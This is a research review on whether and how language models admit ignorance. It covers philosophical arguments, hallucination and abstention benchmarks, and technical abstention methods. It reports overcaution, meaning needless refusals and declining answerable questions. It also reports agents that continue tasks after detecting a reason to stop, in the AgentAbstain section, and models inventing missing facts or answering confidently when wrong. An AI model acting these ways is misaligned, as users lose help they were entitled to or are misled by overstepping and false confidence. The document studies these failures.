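Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's output has no literal meaning. If they are right, a model's "I don't know" can't be accurate or inaccurate in the way a person's statement can. Their premises are that words have a definite meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

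Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she may mean an animal or a baseball bat. Suppose she believes it is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would say that her statement is false, although it would be true on the reading her listeners find natural. Her intention therefore determines what she said. They extend this to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could mean different things in different languages.

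They support the second premise by pointing to how models work. Tokens often don't match meaningful units, and training teaches a model only which tokens tend to follow others. The same design could process proteins or browser histories, so nothing in it marks its vectors as language. They compare a model's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. In their account, readers give the output "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it.

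On this view, a chatbot that writes "I don't know" has not asserted that it lacks knowledge, so it has neither told the truth nor lied, and it has given the user no testimony to rely on. The words could still be useful, just as drivers learn from a fuel gauge even though it asserts nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge from model outputs, but they leave open how this works without testimony.

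Mandelkern and Linzen argue that words can get their meaning from a community's history of using them. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. The claim is false and she knows nothing else about Peano, but she has still said something about him. Models learn from text in which people used words meaningfully, so the models' words could refer in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as her source did. If she heard the name and gave it to her pet aardvark, she would no longer be talking about the mathematician when she used it.

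Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of intention leaves room for a stronger reply. They require only implicit intentions, by which they mean connections from internal representations to behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku has something like this, since its "unknown name" features strengthen the "can't answer" features that lead it to decline. They object that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever the word means. That is true of the vector that enters the network, but later layers combine it with information from the rest of the prompt. They could still reply that such features represent patterns among tokens, not knowledge or its absence. But then the dispute depends on what particular internal states represent, and it can't be settled by looking at the general design of language models.

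"Cerulean" is a hard case for both sides. No community uses the word to mean "unknown", so its history can't explain how it came to express uncertainty in the models' answers. The model that called it a placeholder seemed to give the word a new meaning for that occasion, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think doing so requires an intention. They could answer that the model was imitating people who invent placeholders.

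## How often do current models admit ignorance or confusion when they should?

The leading language models of late 2026 still answer many questions they should decline, at rates that vary greatly between models. The rates also depend on whether the model hasn't learned a fact, the question has no answer, or the input makes no sense. A model can do well in one of these cases and badly in another.

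Many tests count only the times a model answers when it should have declined. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on such a test, so the results mean little without a measure of how often the model declines questions it should have answered.

### Facts a model has not learned

The AA-Omniscience test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, provides up-to-date figures on how models respond when they lack a fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Each question has one short, exact answer. The models work without web search or other tools, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

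Another language model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks a decimal place, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that admits to not knowing counts as not attempted, even if it goes on to name two possible answers. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted replies, the three scores are

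accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a),

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a),

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so it rewards guessing less than scoring accuracy alone does. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right.

In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy. The company has published a tenth of the questions, and developers could in principle train on them. But across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that memorised answers raise the scores.

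In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2, at its "Max" setting, first in both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so about 12% of the model's replies were wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, was therefore about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. When this model doesn't know an answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it admits ignorance.

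The same calculation works for models from the launch of the test in November 2025, with accuracy and hallucination rates from Jackson and colleagues and from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025):

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
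| Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

Opus 4.1 had the highest net score at launch. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. A year later the leader makes far fewer errors, but this is because it knows more, not because it declines more of the questions it can't answer. The two hallucination rates are hard to compare directly because the questions have changed, and the ones Fable 5.2 still gets wrong are probably harder than most of those Opus 4.1 got wrong.

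Whether 12 errors in 100 answers is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does. If each wrong answer subtracted nine points instead of one, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 108, or −29, and would do better by declining every question.

Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. When the benchmark launched, the lowest rate was 26%, and the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three times as high. Gemini 4 Carbon evidently declines to answer nearly every question it would get wrong, but it may also decline questions it could answer. Its accuracy is at most about 66%, because higher accuracy would have put its net score among the top three.

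LFM3-1.7B comes third with a rate of 8%, although with only 1.7 billion parameters it can probably answer few of the questions correctly. A model can reach such a rate without being able to tell which questions it would get wrong. Suppose a small model would get 5% of the questions right if it answered them all, but declines 92% of them at random. Out of 1,000 questions, it answers 80 and gets 4 right and 76 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 76 out of the 996 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 7.6%, even though 95% of the answers it gives are wrong.

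A low hallucination rate is therefore impressive only in a model that also gets many questions right. Even then, it doesn't show how often the model declines questions it would have answered correctly. To measure that, testers would need the model's forced answers to the questions it declined, which Kumaran and colleagues had for GPT-4o.

### Facts that have changed

AA-Omniscience uses questions with one settled answer, but the answers to many questions people ask chatbots change over time or vary by place, and a model may not detect that its information is out of date.

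For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers marked the replies on five criteria, including whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty and whether it recognised that its knowledge might be out of date.

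Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. These false commitments are unusual because the answer was once right, or is right for some users. A model could give such an answer with high confidence and perfect consistency.

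In an earlier trial, Full Fact identified 39 major errors by chatbots in five months. For example, most of the models it asked said that an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight was real. Some chatbots corrected their errors days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, probably because new information was available and not because of doubt about the first answer. One project asked 22 questions and the other counted errors, so they show what kinds of mistakes chatbots make but not how often they make them in ordinary use.

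### Questions without an answer

A dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give, at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, use this example of a question that nobody could answer as it stands. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which they group into six kinds:

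- **Answer unknown:** nobody has established an agreed answer.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue.
- **Stale:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- **Subjective:** the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- **Underspecified context:** the accompanying passage or problem lacks a necessary detail.
- **Underspecified intent:** it is unclear what the user is asking for.

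They also made maths and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

The benchmark's definition of abstention includes saying "I don't know", pointing out a false assumption, answering only part of the question and asking a clarifying question. A clarifying question would be the most useful reply to the dog's owner, but the results don't show how often models ask for the missing detail, because the benchmark counts all these replies together.

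Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and mainly measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference to average recall, which was similar for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. False abstention was less of a problem, because most abstentions were on questions that called for them.

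Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from, and abstention was 24% lower on average. Abstention fell even on maths and science, where the reasoning models answered more of the answerable questions correctly. In many failures, the model invented the missing information and then solved the problem.

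They found a similar effect in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question as the models learned from example conversations and from preferences between answers. It then fell after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Such rewards create an incentive to guess, which may explain the drop.

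Raising the s1.1 model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell, depending on the dataset. A prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little loss of precision.

The language model that judged the replies matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between the tested models are unreliable. The tested models are also old; the strongest included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

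Later work found the same weakness in other reasoning models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven of them on answerable and unanswerable questions. The reasoning models tended to do worse on the unanswerable questions than on the answerable ones, while their instruction-tuned versions did better on them. Part of this difference could be because the reasoning models answered the answerable questions better. But they also wrote at least as much reasoning about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, so they were not stopping once they found that something was missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to express this.

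Systems that process images as well as text have trouble both recognizing unanswerable questions and answering answerable ones. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested several on 2,079 questions that researchers had made unanswerable, and on answerable ones. No system scored above 65% on both. Those that recognized more of the unanswerable questions got fewer of the answerable ones right.

### Removing the right answer

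In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in October 2026 and reported both kinds of error. They used 194 questions based on findings in Arctic research, each with four possible answers and the option "I abstain from answering". One version of each question included the right answer. In the other, a wrong answer replaced it, so the only correct choice was to abstain. Eight models answered both versions three times.

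The last column of this table follows from their other figures and is approximate:

| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Answered, right answer missing | Share of answers that were right when the right answer was listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 25.9% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 49.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 52.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 53.1% | 69% |
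| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 89.7% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 91.4% | 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 97.9% | 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 98.5% | 52% |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as false, because the right answer was among the options. That is too strict a test of whether a model knows its limits, since a model that can't tell which answer is right has good reason to abstain. ChatGPT Astra abstained most but was nearly always right when it answered. The two ChatGPT 5.6 models almost never abstained and got more than 40% of the questions wrong.

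Astra's caution still led it to miss many right answers. It answered about 34% of the questions correctly, compared with about 58% for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. If Astra would do at least as well as Sol when made to answer, it needlessly declined at least 23% of the questions. Having the option to abstain may itself have contributed, as in the Abstention Inflation that Ling and colleagues observed.

Removing the right answer from the options raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and ChatGPT Astra (11.1). Astra answered 37% of the questions when the right answer was listed, almost always correctly, and 26% when it was missing. If these were mostly the same questions, Astra usually chose a wrong answer when the right one was removed. It may have been choosing the best answer on the list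 without working out what the answer should be. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2022, when their models rarely chose "none of the above".

Language models wrote and checked the test's questions, and no expert reviewed them, so some of the supposedly wrong answers may be defensible.

### Instructions that a model should not carry out

Many models now work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. An agent that fails to stop when it should may change a file or send a message that it shouldn't have. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 15 models on tasks that they should not complete. On tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped in 79.4% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 67.7% and Kimi K2.5 in 48.5%.

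Every model's most common failure was to detect a reason to stop but continue anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 17.5% of runs and Kimi K2.5 in 34.0%. They failed to look for the relevant information less often, in 1.0% and 16.5% of runs respectively. The reasoning models that detect a missing fact and then assume one similarly fail to act on what they detect.

Models that control robots rarely object to faulty instructions unless the prompt tells them to watch for faults. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on faulty instructions, including contradictory and physically impossible ones. GPT 5.4 Mini abstained on about 12% of them by default and on 82% with a defensive prompt. For Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model made for robots, the rate rose from 19% to 92%. These rates cover only faulty instructions, so they don't show how often the defensive prompt would make a model abstain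 on good ones.

### When does an input make no sense?

Non-understanding means finding no usable interpretation, and surprisingly few sentences lack one. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) took 200 sentences from five collections of odd or supposedly meaningless English and asked two small language models to invent a situation in which each sentence would make sense. People then rated the sentences from 1 ("nonsensical") to 7 ("makes sense"), first alone and then with the invented situation.

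The average rating rose from about 3.9 to about 5.4. Both raters gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" a 1 on its own, but it reached 6 with either model's context. In one context, flashes of lightning made the objects in a portrait appear to run. Neither model succeeded with other sentences, such as "Every eggplant wasn't dropping by every mall". The ratings are noisy because the raters agreed only weakly.

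Without a context, the models rated the sentences as less sensible than people did, although they could invent contexts in which many of them made sense. So a chatbot that finds a meaning in a strange sentence isn't necessarily making a mistake, but it is if it presents an invented meaning as an established one, or as what the user obviously meant.

### Invented terms

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, tested 23 models on 62,411 terms and names that don't seem to exist. They recombined parts of real terms and names, and kept only the results that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then used it to change "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". The made-up names included "Battle for Wagner" and "Octave of Florian".

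Some prompts asked whether the term existed. Others assumed that it did, and asked what it meant, when it originated or where someone discovered it. A reply counted as a hallucination unless the model abstained, for instance by expressing uncertainty, asking for context, suggesting that the user had mistyped a real term or openly guessing from the word's parts. The table gives hallucination rates on a sample of the invented terms:

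| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (medium reasoning) | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |

Most of these models rejected an invented term when asked directly whether it existed, but explained it much more often when the question presupposed that it did. They evidently had some information that the term was unfamiliar but did not always use it. A user who suspects a term is made up will therefore get a more reliable reply by asking whether it exists than by asking what it means.

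Larger or more specialised models were not consistently better. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters explained 50.9% of the invented terms, about twice the rate of the 8-billion version. A medical version of Gemma hallucinated less than the general model on invented medical terms (47.2% versus 90.1%), but a legal version of Mistral hallucinated more than its general model on invented legal terms (89.7% versus 63.8%).

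Jung and Gonen also asked models about common real terms to check for false abstention. The models that were best at rejecting invented terms, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more often on real ones, so part of their success seems to come from a general tendency to decline. Models' abstention rates on invented terms had a correlation of 0.78 with their rates on rare real terms, compared with 0.31 for common terms. This suggests that the test also gives some indication of how models handle rare real terms.

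Replies counted as abstentions can still contain false claims. Jung and Gonen found such claims in 11 of the 64 abstentions they checked. When asked about a made-up "Delta Air train crash", one model said the crash was not widely known, then described an accident at Los Angeles airport that Jung and Gonen marked as hallucinated.

The scoring may be too harsh on questions about meaning. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Someone who knows that levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is skin inflammation can work out a reasonable meaning, even if no document uses the phrase. A model that gives this meaning without marking it as a guess overstates its knowledge, but its answer is not arbitrary. This objection is weaker for questions about dates and places, since nobody can work out when or where a non-existent thing originated.

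Jung and Gonen note that chatbots with web search often do better because the search finds nothing. Search helps less with rare terms that return some results, and some users can't allow it for privacy or security reasons.

### Nonsense in technical language

A question can also consist entirely of real terms that don't fit together, for example by asking for the tensile strength of a company's dividend policy. BullshitBench v2, by Peter Gostev, contains 100 nonsensical questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. According to Arena, an organisation that ranks AI models, three language models grade each reply. A reply is "green" if the tested model clearly rejected the question, "amber" if it noticed a problem but still went along with the premise, and "red" if it answered as if the question were valid.

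Across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the share of green replies ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, and Claude models took the top 11 places. The best results from other developers included 78% for Qwen 3.5, 67% for a version of Grok 4.20, and 48% each for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models were not always better, as the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, alongside models from OpenAI and Google.

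More reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it lowered the score. Arena suggests that training for reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra effort to construct an answer. That matches the AbstentionBench results. But the large differences between developers suggest that training can also teach models to reject nonsense.

The ranking depends heavily on how one treats amber replies. A critique of the benchmark, also titled *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the score mixes the ability to detect nonsense with a style of reply, because it mainly rewards a clear refusal to engage. For example, in results that petergpt added to the project's own page, *BullshitBench v2*, in May 2026, the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions (green), partly challenged 39 (amber) and accepted 27. It therefore noticed something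 wrong in 73 cases, more than twice its number of green replies.

A partial challenge could be a good reply if it names the problem and then answers the nearest sensible question, or a poor one if it mentions a doubt and then gives advice based on nonsense. The benchmark also contains no sensible questions, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. The results therefore don't show how often the leading models would reject a question that was merely unusual.

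## How does a learned admission of ignorance differ from a structural check?

A learned admission of ignorance depends on which words training made likely after a prompt. A structural check applies a fixed rule, so its outcome doesn't depend on how a user phrases the request. The check can guarantee only the property it tests, such as the format of an answer or the presence of a record in a database. Many real systems combine the two. For example, a program may withhold a model's answer when a confidence score is too low, although the score comes from the model.

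### Two ways to catch a mistyped number

Suppose a library's chatbot looks up books by ISBN, the 13-digit number that identifies an edition. To check an ISBN, a program multiplies its digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adds the results. The total must be a multiple of 10. For 978-0-306-40615-7, it is 100. If a user types a 5 instead of the 4, the total is 103 and the program returns an error. The chatbot's model might also write "That ISBN doesn't look right" without running the program.

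| | The model writes "That ISBN doesn't look right" | The program checks the total |
|---|---|---|
| What computes the decision? | Token probabilities, based on the whole conversation | A fixed formula, based on 13 digits |
| Can wording in the prompt change it? | Yes | No, if the program gets the same digits |
| What guarantee does it give, and on what assumption? | None for the next prompt; tests show only how often it works on similar ones | It catches every error in a single digit, if the program runs correctly |
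| What does a failure look like to the user? | A fluent answer about a wrong number, or doubts about a correct one | No error message for a wrong number that happens to pass |

The wording of a prompt or further training can weaken any learned behaviour, even one that worked in every test. Neither affects the formula, but the formula has limits. A user who swaps the 6 and the 1 types 978-0-306-40165-7, which has a total of 90 and passes. A correct total also doesn't show that the library owns the book or that the user wants it. If the model copies the number from the conversation into the program, it may make a mistake, and the formula then checks the wrong number.

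### A token that means "I don't know"

The most learned designs give the model a special token for ignorance and train it to predict that token. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a token named IDK to the vocabulary of existing models and continued their pretraining on ordinary text. Whenever the model's most likely next token was wrong, they used the loss

loss = −(1 − u) log p(correct token) − u log p(IDK),

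with u = ½ × (1 − p(correct token) / p(most likely token)).

If a model continues "Paris is the capital of" with "Germany" at 60% and "France" at 30%, u is ½ × (1 − 0.5), or 0.25, so training pushes the model towards 75% "France" and 25% IDK. If the model's most likely token is already correct, the loss is the usual cross-entropy plus −log(1 − p(IDK)), which penalises any probability on IDK. The factor ½ keeps IDK from becoming a better prediction than the correct token. Without these two safeguards, the models learned to put most of their probability on IDK everywhere.

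Cohen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, on PopQA, a set of factual questions that they rephrased as sentences to complete. Precision, the share of the given answers that were right, rose from 35.5% to 78.1%. Recall, the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, fell from 35.5% to 20.5%. These two figures also determine how many questions each version answered, out of every 100:

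| Method | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 35.5 | 64.5 |
| Threshold on the first token's probability | 31.9 | 20.6 | 11.3 |
| Agreement in meaning between samples | 29.7 | 20.4 | 9.3 |
| IDK token | 26.2 | 20.5 | 5.7 |

The IDK token eliminated more than 90% of the wrong answers, but also about 40% of the right ones. It eliminated a much smaller share of the right answers on TriviaQA's trivia questions, where precision rose from 52.0% to 72.5% and recall stayed at 52.0%.

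A program can detect a reserved token, such as IDK, by its number in the vocabulary, whereas "I don't know" has many variants, and researchers often need another language model to recognise them. But IDK has a logit like any other token, so it appears only if the sampler picks it. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong replies from the trained Mistral model. In 68.5% of them, the model gave the same wrong answer as before training. In another 16%, it abstained in ordinary words, such as "unknown" or "mystery", which a program looking for the token would have missed.

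The IDK token also doesn't always mark a missing fact. The training loss rewards it wherever the next word is hard to predict, and in ordinary text this is often because several words would fit. When Cohen and colleagues had the model write summaries, they had the program ignore IDK because the token was likely to appear somewhere in a long text.

### Tokens that announce a refusal

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on example replies that began with a special token, either "refuse" or "respond". The model then predicts one of the two before it writes anything else. The refusals in the training data covered harmful requests as well as incomplete and unanswerable questions, so a single refuse token does not distinguish policy refusal from abstention.

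Because the decision comes at a known position, a program can read the refuse token's probability and insert the token whenever that probability is above a threshold. This lets a developer adjust how often the model refuses without retraining it. A threshold of 0.1 roughly doubled the share of answerable requests that the model refused. Jain and colleagues got better results with five refuse tokens, each for a different reason for refusing. Lowering the threshold for only two of them raised the refusal rate on questions with no determinate answer from 85.6% to 93.6%, while needless refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

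The token influences the text that follows but does not determine it. After a refuse token, the model refused 1,019 times and answered 29 times. After a respond token, it answered 277 times and refused 46 times. The text did not match the token in 5.5% of replies. In many of the 29 cases, the model wrote that it had no personal opinions and then answered anyway, which is arguably a good reply. Jain and colleagues note that the text is not guaranteed to match the token.

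A developer could have a program stop generation at the refuse token and display a fixed message, so that the user always sees a refusal when the model predicts the token. Training would still determine whether the model predicts the token for a question it can't answer.

### Thresholds on a confidence score

The idea of letting a classifier decline uncertain cases is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes an optimum rule, which is to reject a case when the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold that depends on the penalties for errors and rejections. Reducing errors means rejecting more cases. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of two classes where the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error. The classifier should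 then answer only if one class has a probability above 80%. The same calculation determines when guessing is worthwhile on a test that penalizes wrong answers.

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct, but a language model's often aren't, so developers use whatever score best separates its right answers from its wrong ones, such as agreement between samples or the output of a probe. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this a dependent rejector because it uses information from the model that makes the prediction. IDK and refusal tokens are integrated rejectors, which are part of the model. A separated rejector examines only the input, before the model processes it. It can detect inputs unlike the training data, but it can't detect the model's difficulties with a particular question.

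With a threshold, a program outside the model makes the final decision. It withholds any answer that scores below the threshold, however confident the answer sounds. The wording of the prompt can still change the score, and a wrong answer with a high score may still reach the user.

An outside threshold is hard to compare with training the model to abstain, because a system's error rate depends on how many questions it answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two models in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident answers. They therefore adjusted the threshold until the system using it answered the same share of questions as the trained model.

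One study compared thresholds applied from outside the model with TruthRL, a training method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL made fewer errors than a threshold applied to the same starting model, but the two were about equally good at choosing which questions to decline. The starting model had got 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined wrong, compared with 84.6% of those declined by a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how far sampled answers differ in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, since its training also rewarded accuracy.

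Zhang and colleagues then trained the starting models for accuracy alone and applied a threshold to the results. When they used a probe to produce the score, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage is small, but the threshold can also be adjusted. When they trained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases.

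The division of labour requires maintenance. Accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, so Zhang and colleagues had to refit the probe afterwards. An operator who updates a model but keeps the old probe and threshold could get many more errors without noticing.

### Conformal abstention

A threshold that worked on past questions may not work on the next one. Conformal methods set the threshold so that, under a stated assumption, the rate of wrong answers stays below a limit. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to language models.

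Suppose a developer has 99 questions with known answers, called the calibration set, and will accept a wrong answer on at most 10% of future questions. For each question, the model gives one main answer and ten further samples. The score is the number of samples that match the main answer. The developer looks for the lowest threshold that satisfies

(number of wrong answers given + 1) / (99 + 1) ≤ 10%.

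Made-up results might look like this:

| Matches required | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | (Wrong + 1) / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 38 | 39% |
| 6 | 68 | 14 | 15% |
| 7 | 61 | 11 | 12% |
| 8 | 52 | 8 | 9% |
| 9 | 43 | 5 | 6% |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 4% |

The developer chooses 8 matches, and the program replaces every answer with a lower score by "I don't know".

The guarantee is possible because the added 1 counts the next question as a wrong answer. If the developer already knew the result for that question, they could use all 100 questions in the calculation, and the threshold would allow at most 10 wrong answers. The next question is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its chance of being one of those 10 is at most 10%. The developer doesn't know the result, but assuming a wrong answer can only make the threshold stricter.

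This limit is an average over calibration sets as well as new questions, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give limits that hold with high probability if the questions are independent. Under their simplest formula, a developer with 99 questions can be 95% sure only that the rate is below about 21%. With 10,000 questions, that upper limit falls to about 11%.

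The guarantee also covers wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Users see only the answers given, so the error rate among those probably matters more to them. In the example, it is 15% (8 of 52). Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, propose a lower limit on the share of given answers that are right. If we ignore ties between scores, their formula gives 82.5% for the example, slightly below the observed 84.6%.

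But the formula treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set, 61 out of 99, as its exact accuracy on new questions. With so few questions, that estimate could easily be off by five points, so the limit is less firm than the word "guarantee" suggests. In the paper's experiments on six sets of questions, an average of 75.0% of the answers the model gave were right.

No conformal method can fix a score that fails to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the example, three wrong answers matched all ten samples. A developer who wanted an error rate of 2% could achieve it only with a threshold that made the model decline every question. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses such consistent errors.

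Softmax scores for images have the same problem. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2026) describes a network that gave a confidence of 1.0 to an image it classified correctly and 0.998 to one it misclassified. A guarantee that holds on average across thousands of images can still be useless for telling these two apart.

### Nothing fits, or too much fits

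When the possible outputs are few, a conformal method can also indicate why it rejects an input. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) shows this for two classes. Suppose a telephone system must decide whether a caller wants to book a room or cancel a booking. A program pairs the message with each label in turn and compares the pair to earlier examples. With an error limit of 5%, it drops a label if the pair ranks among the strangest 5%.

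If one label remains, the system acts on it. If none remains, the message resembles nothing the system has handled, which is called novelty rejection. If both remain, the system can't choose between them, which is called ambiguity rejection. The two kinds of rejection correspond closely to two forms of non-understanding in a dialogue system, finding no interpretation and finding several equally good ones, and the system could respond differently to each.

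The 5% limit applies to all messages, and the errors are unevenly distributed. A set with both labels always contains the right one, while an empty set never does. The error rate among the messages on which the system acts is therefore

(5% − share of empty sets) / (share of sets with one label).

If half of the messages are left with one label and the other half with both, the system is wrong on 10% of the messages it acts on. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that several earlier studies used incorrect formulas for this error rate.

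### When the guarantee fails

These guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration questions and the new question is equally probable. This holds if all the questions are random draws from the same source, but fails if, for example, a developer calibrates on trivia and users ask about medicine.

It can also fail when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only how the model ran. They used conformal prediction to produce, for each multiple-choice question, a list of options that should include the right one 90% of the time. The lists for eight small models included the right option 90.2% of the time when the models ran with the same settings in calibration and use. When the settings differed, the average was 63.9% and the worst case 50.8%.

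The settings were quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, and temperature, which divides the logits before softmax. Suppose three options have logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 2, their probabilities are 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. At 0.5, they are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. A rule that keeps every option above 10% would keep the third option at a temperature of 2 but drop it at 0.5.

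The same change of settings made the lists include the right answer much less often for some models and question sets, slightly less often for others, and sometimes more often than intended. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately for each likely combination of settings and using the most cautious of the resulting thresholds. This restores the guarantee for those combinations but makes the lists longer.

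A change in the questions can be just as damaging. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested methods that stop a reasoning model when a maths question can't be answered as it stands. One method used a probe, with a threshold calibrated on answerable questions. It stopped two 14-billion-parameter models on 3% and 6% of answerable questions similar to the calibration set, but on 31% to 41% of those in two less similar sets. The researchers say strict exchangeability is almost never possible in practice.

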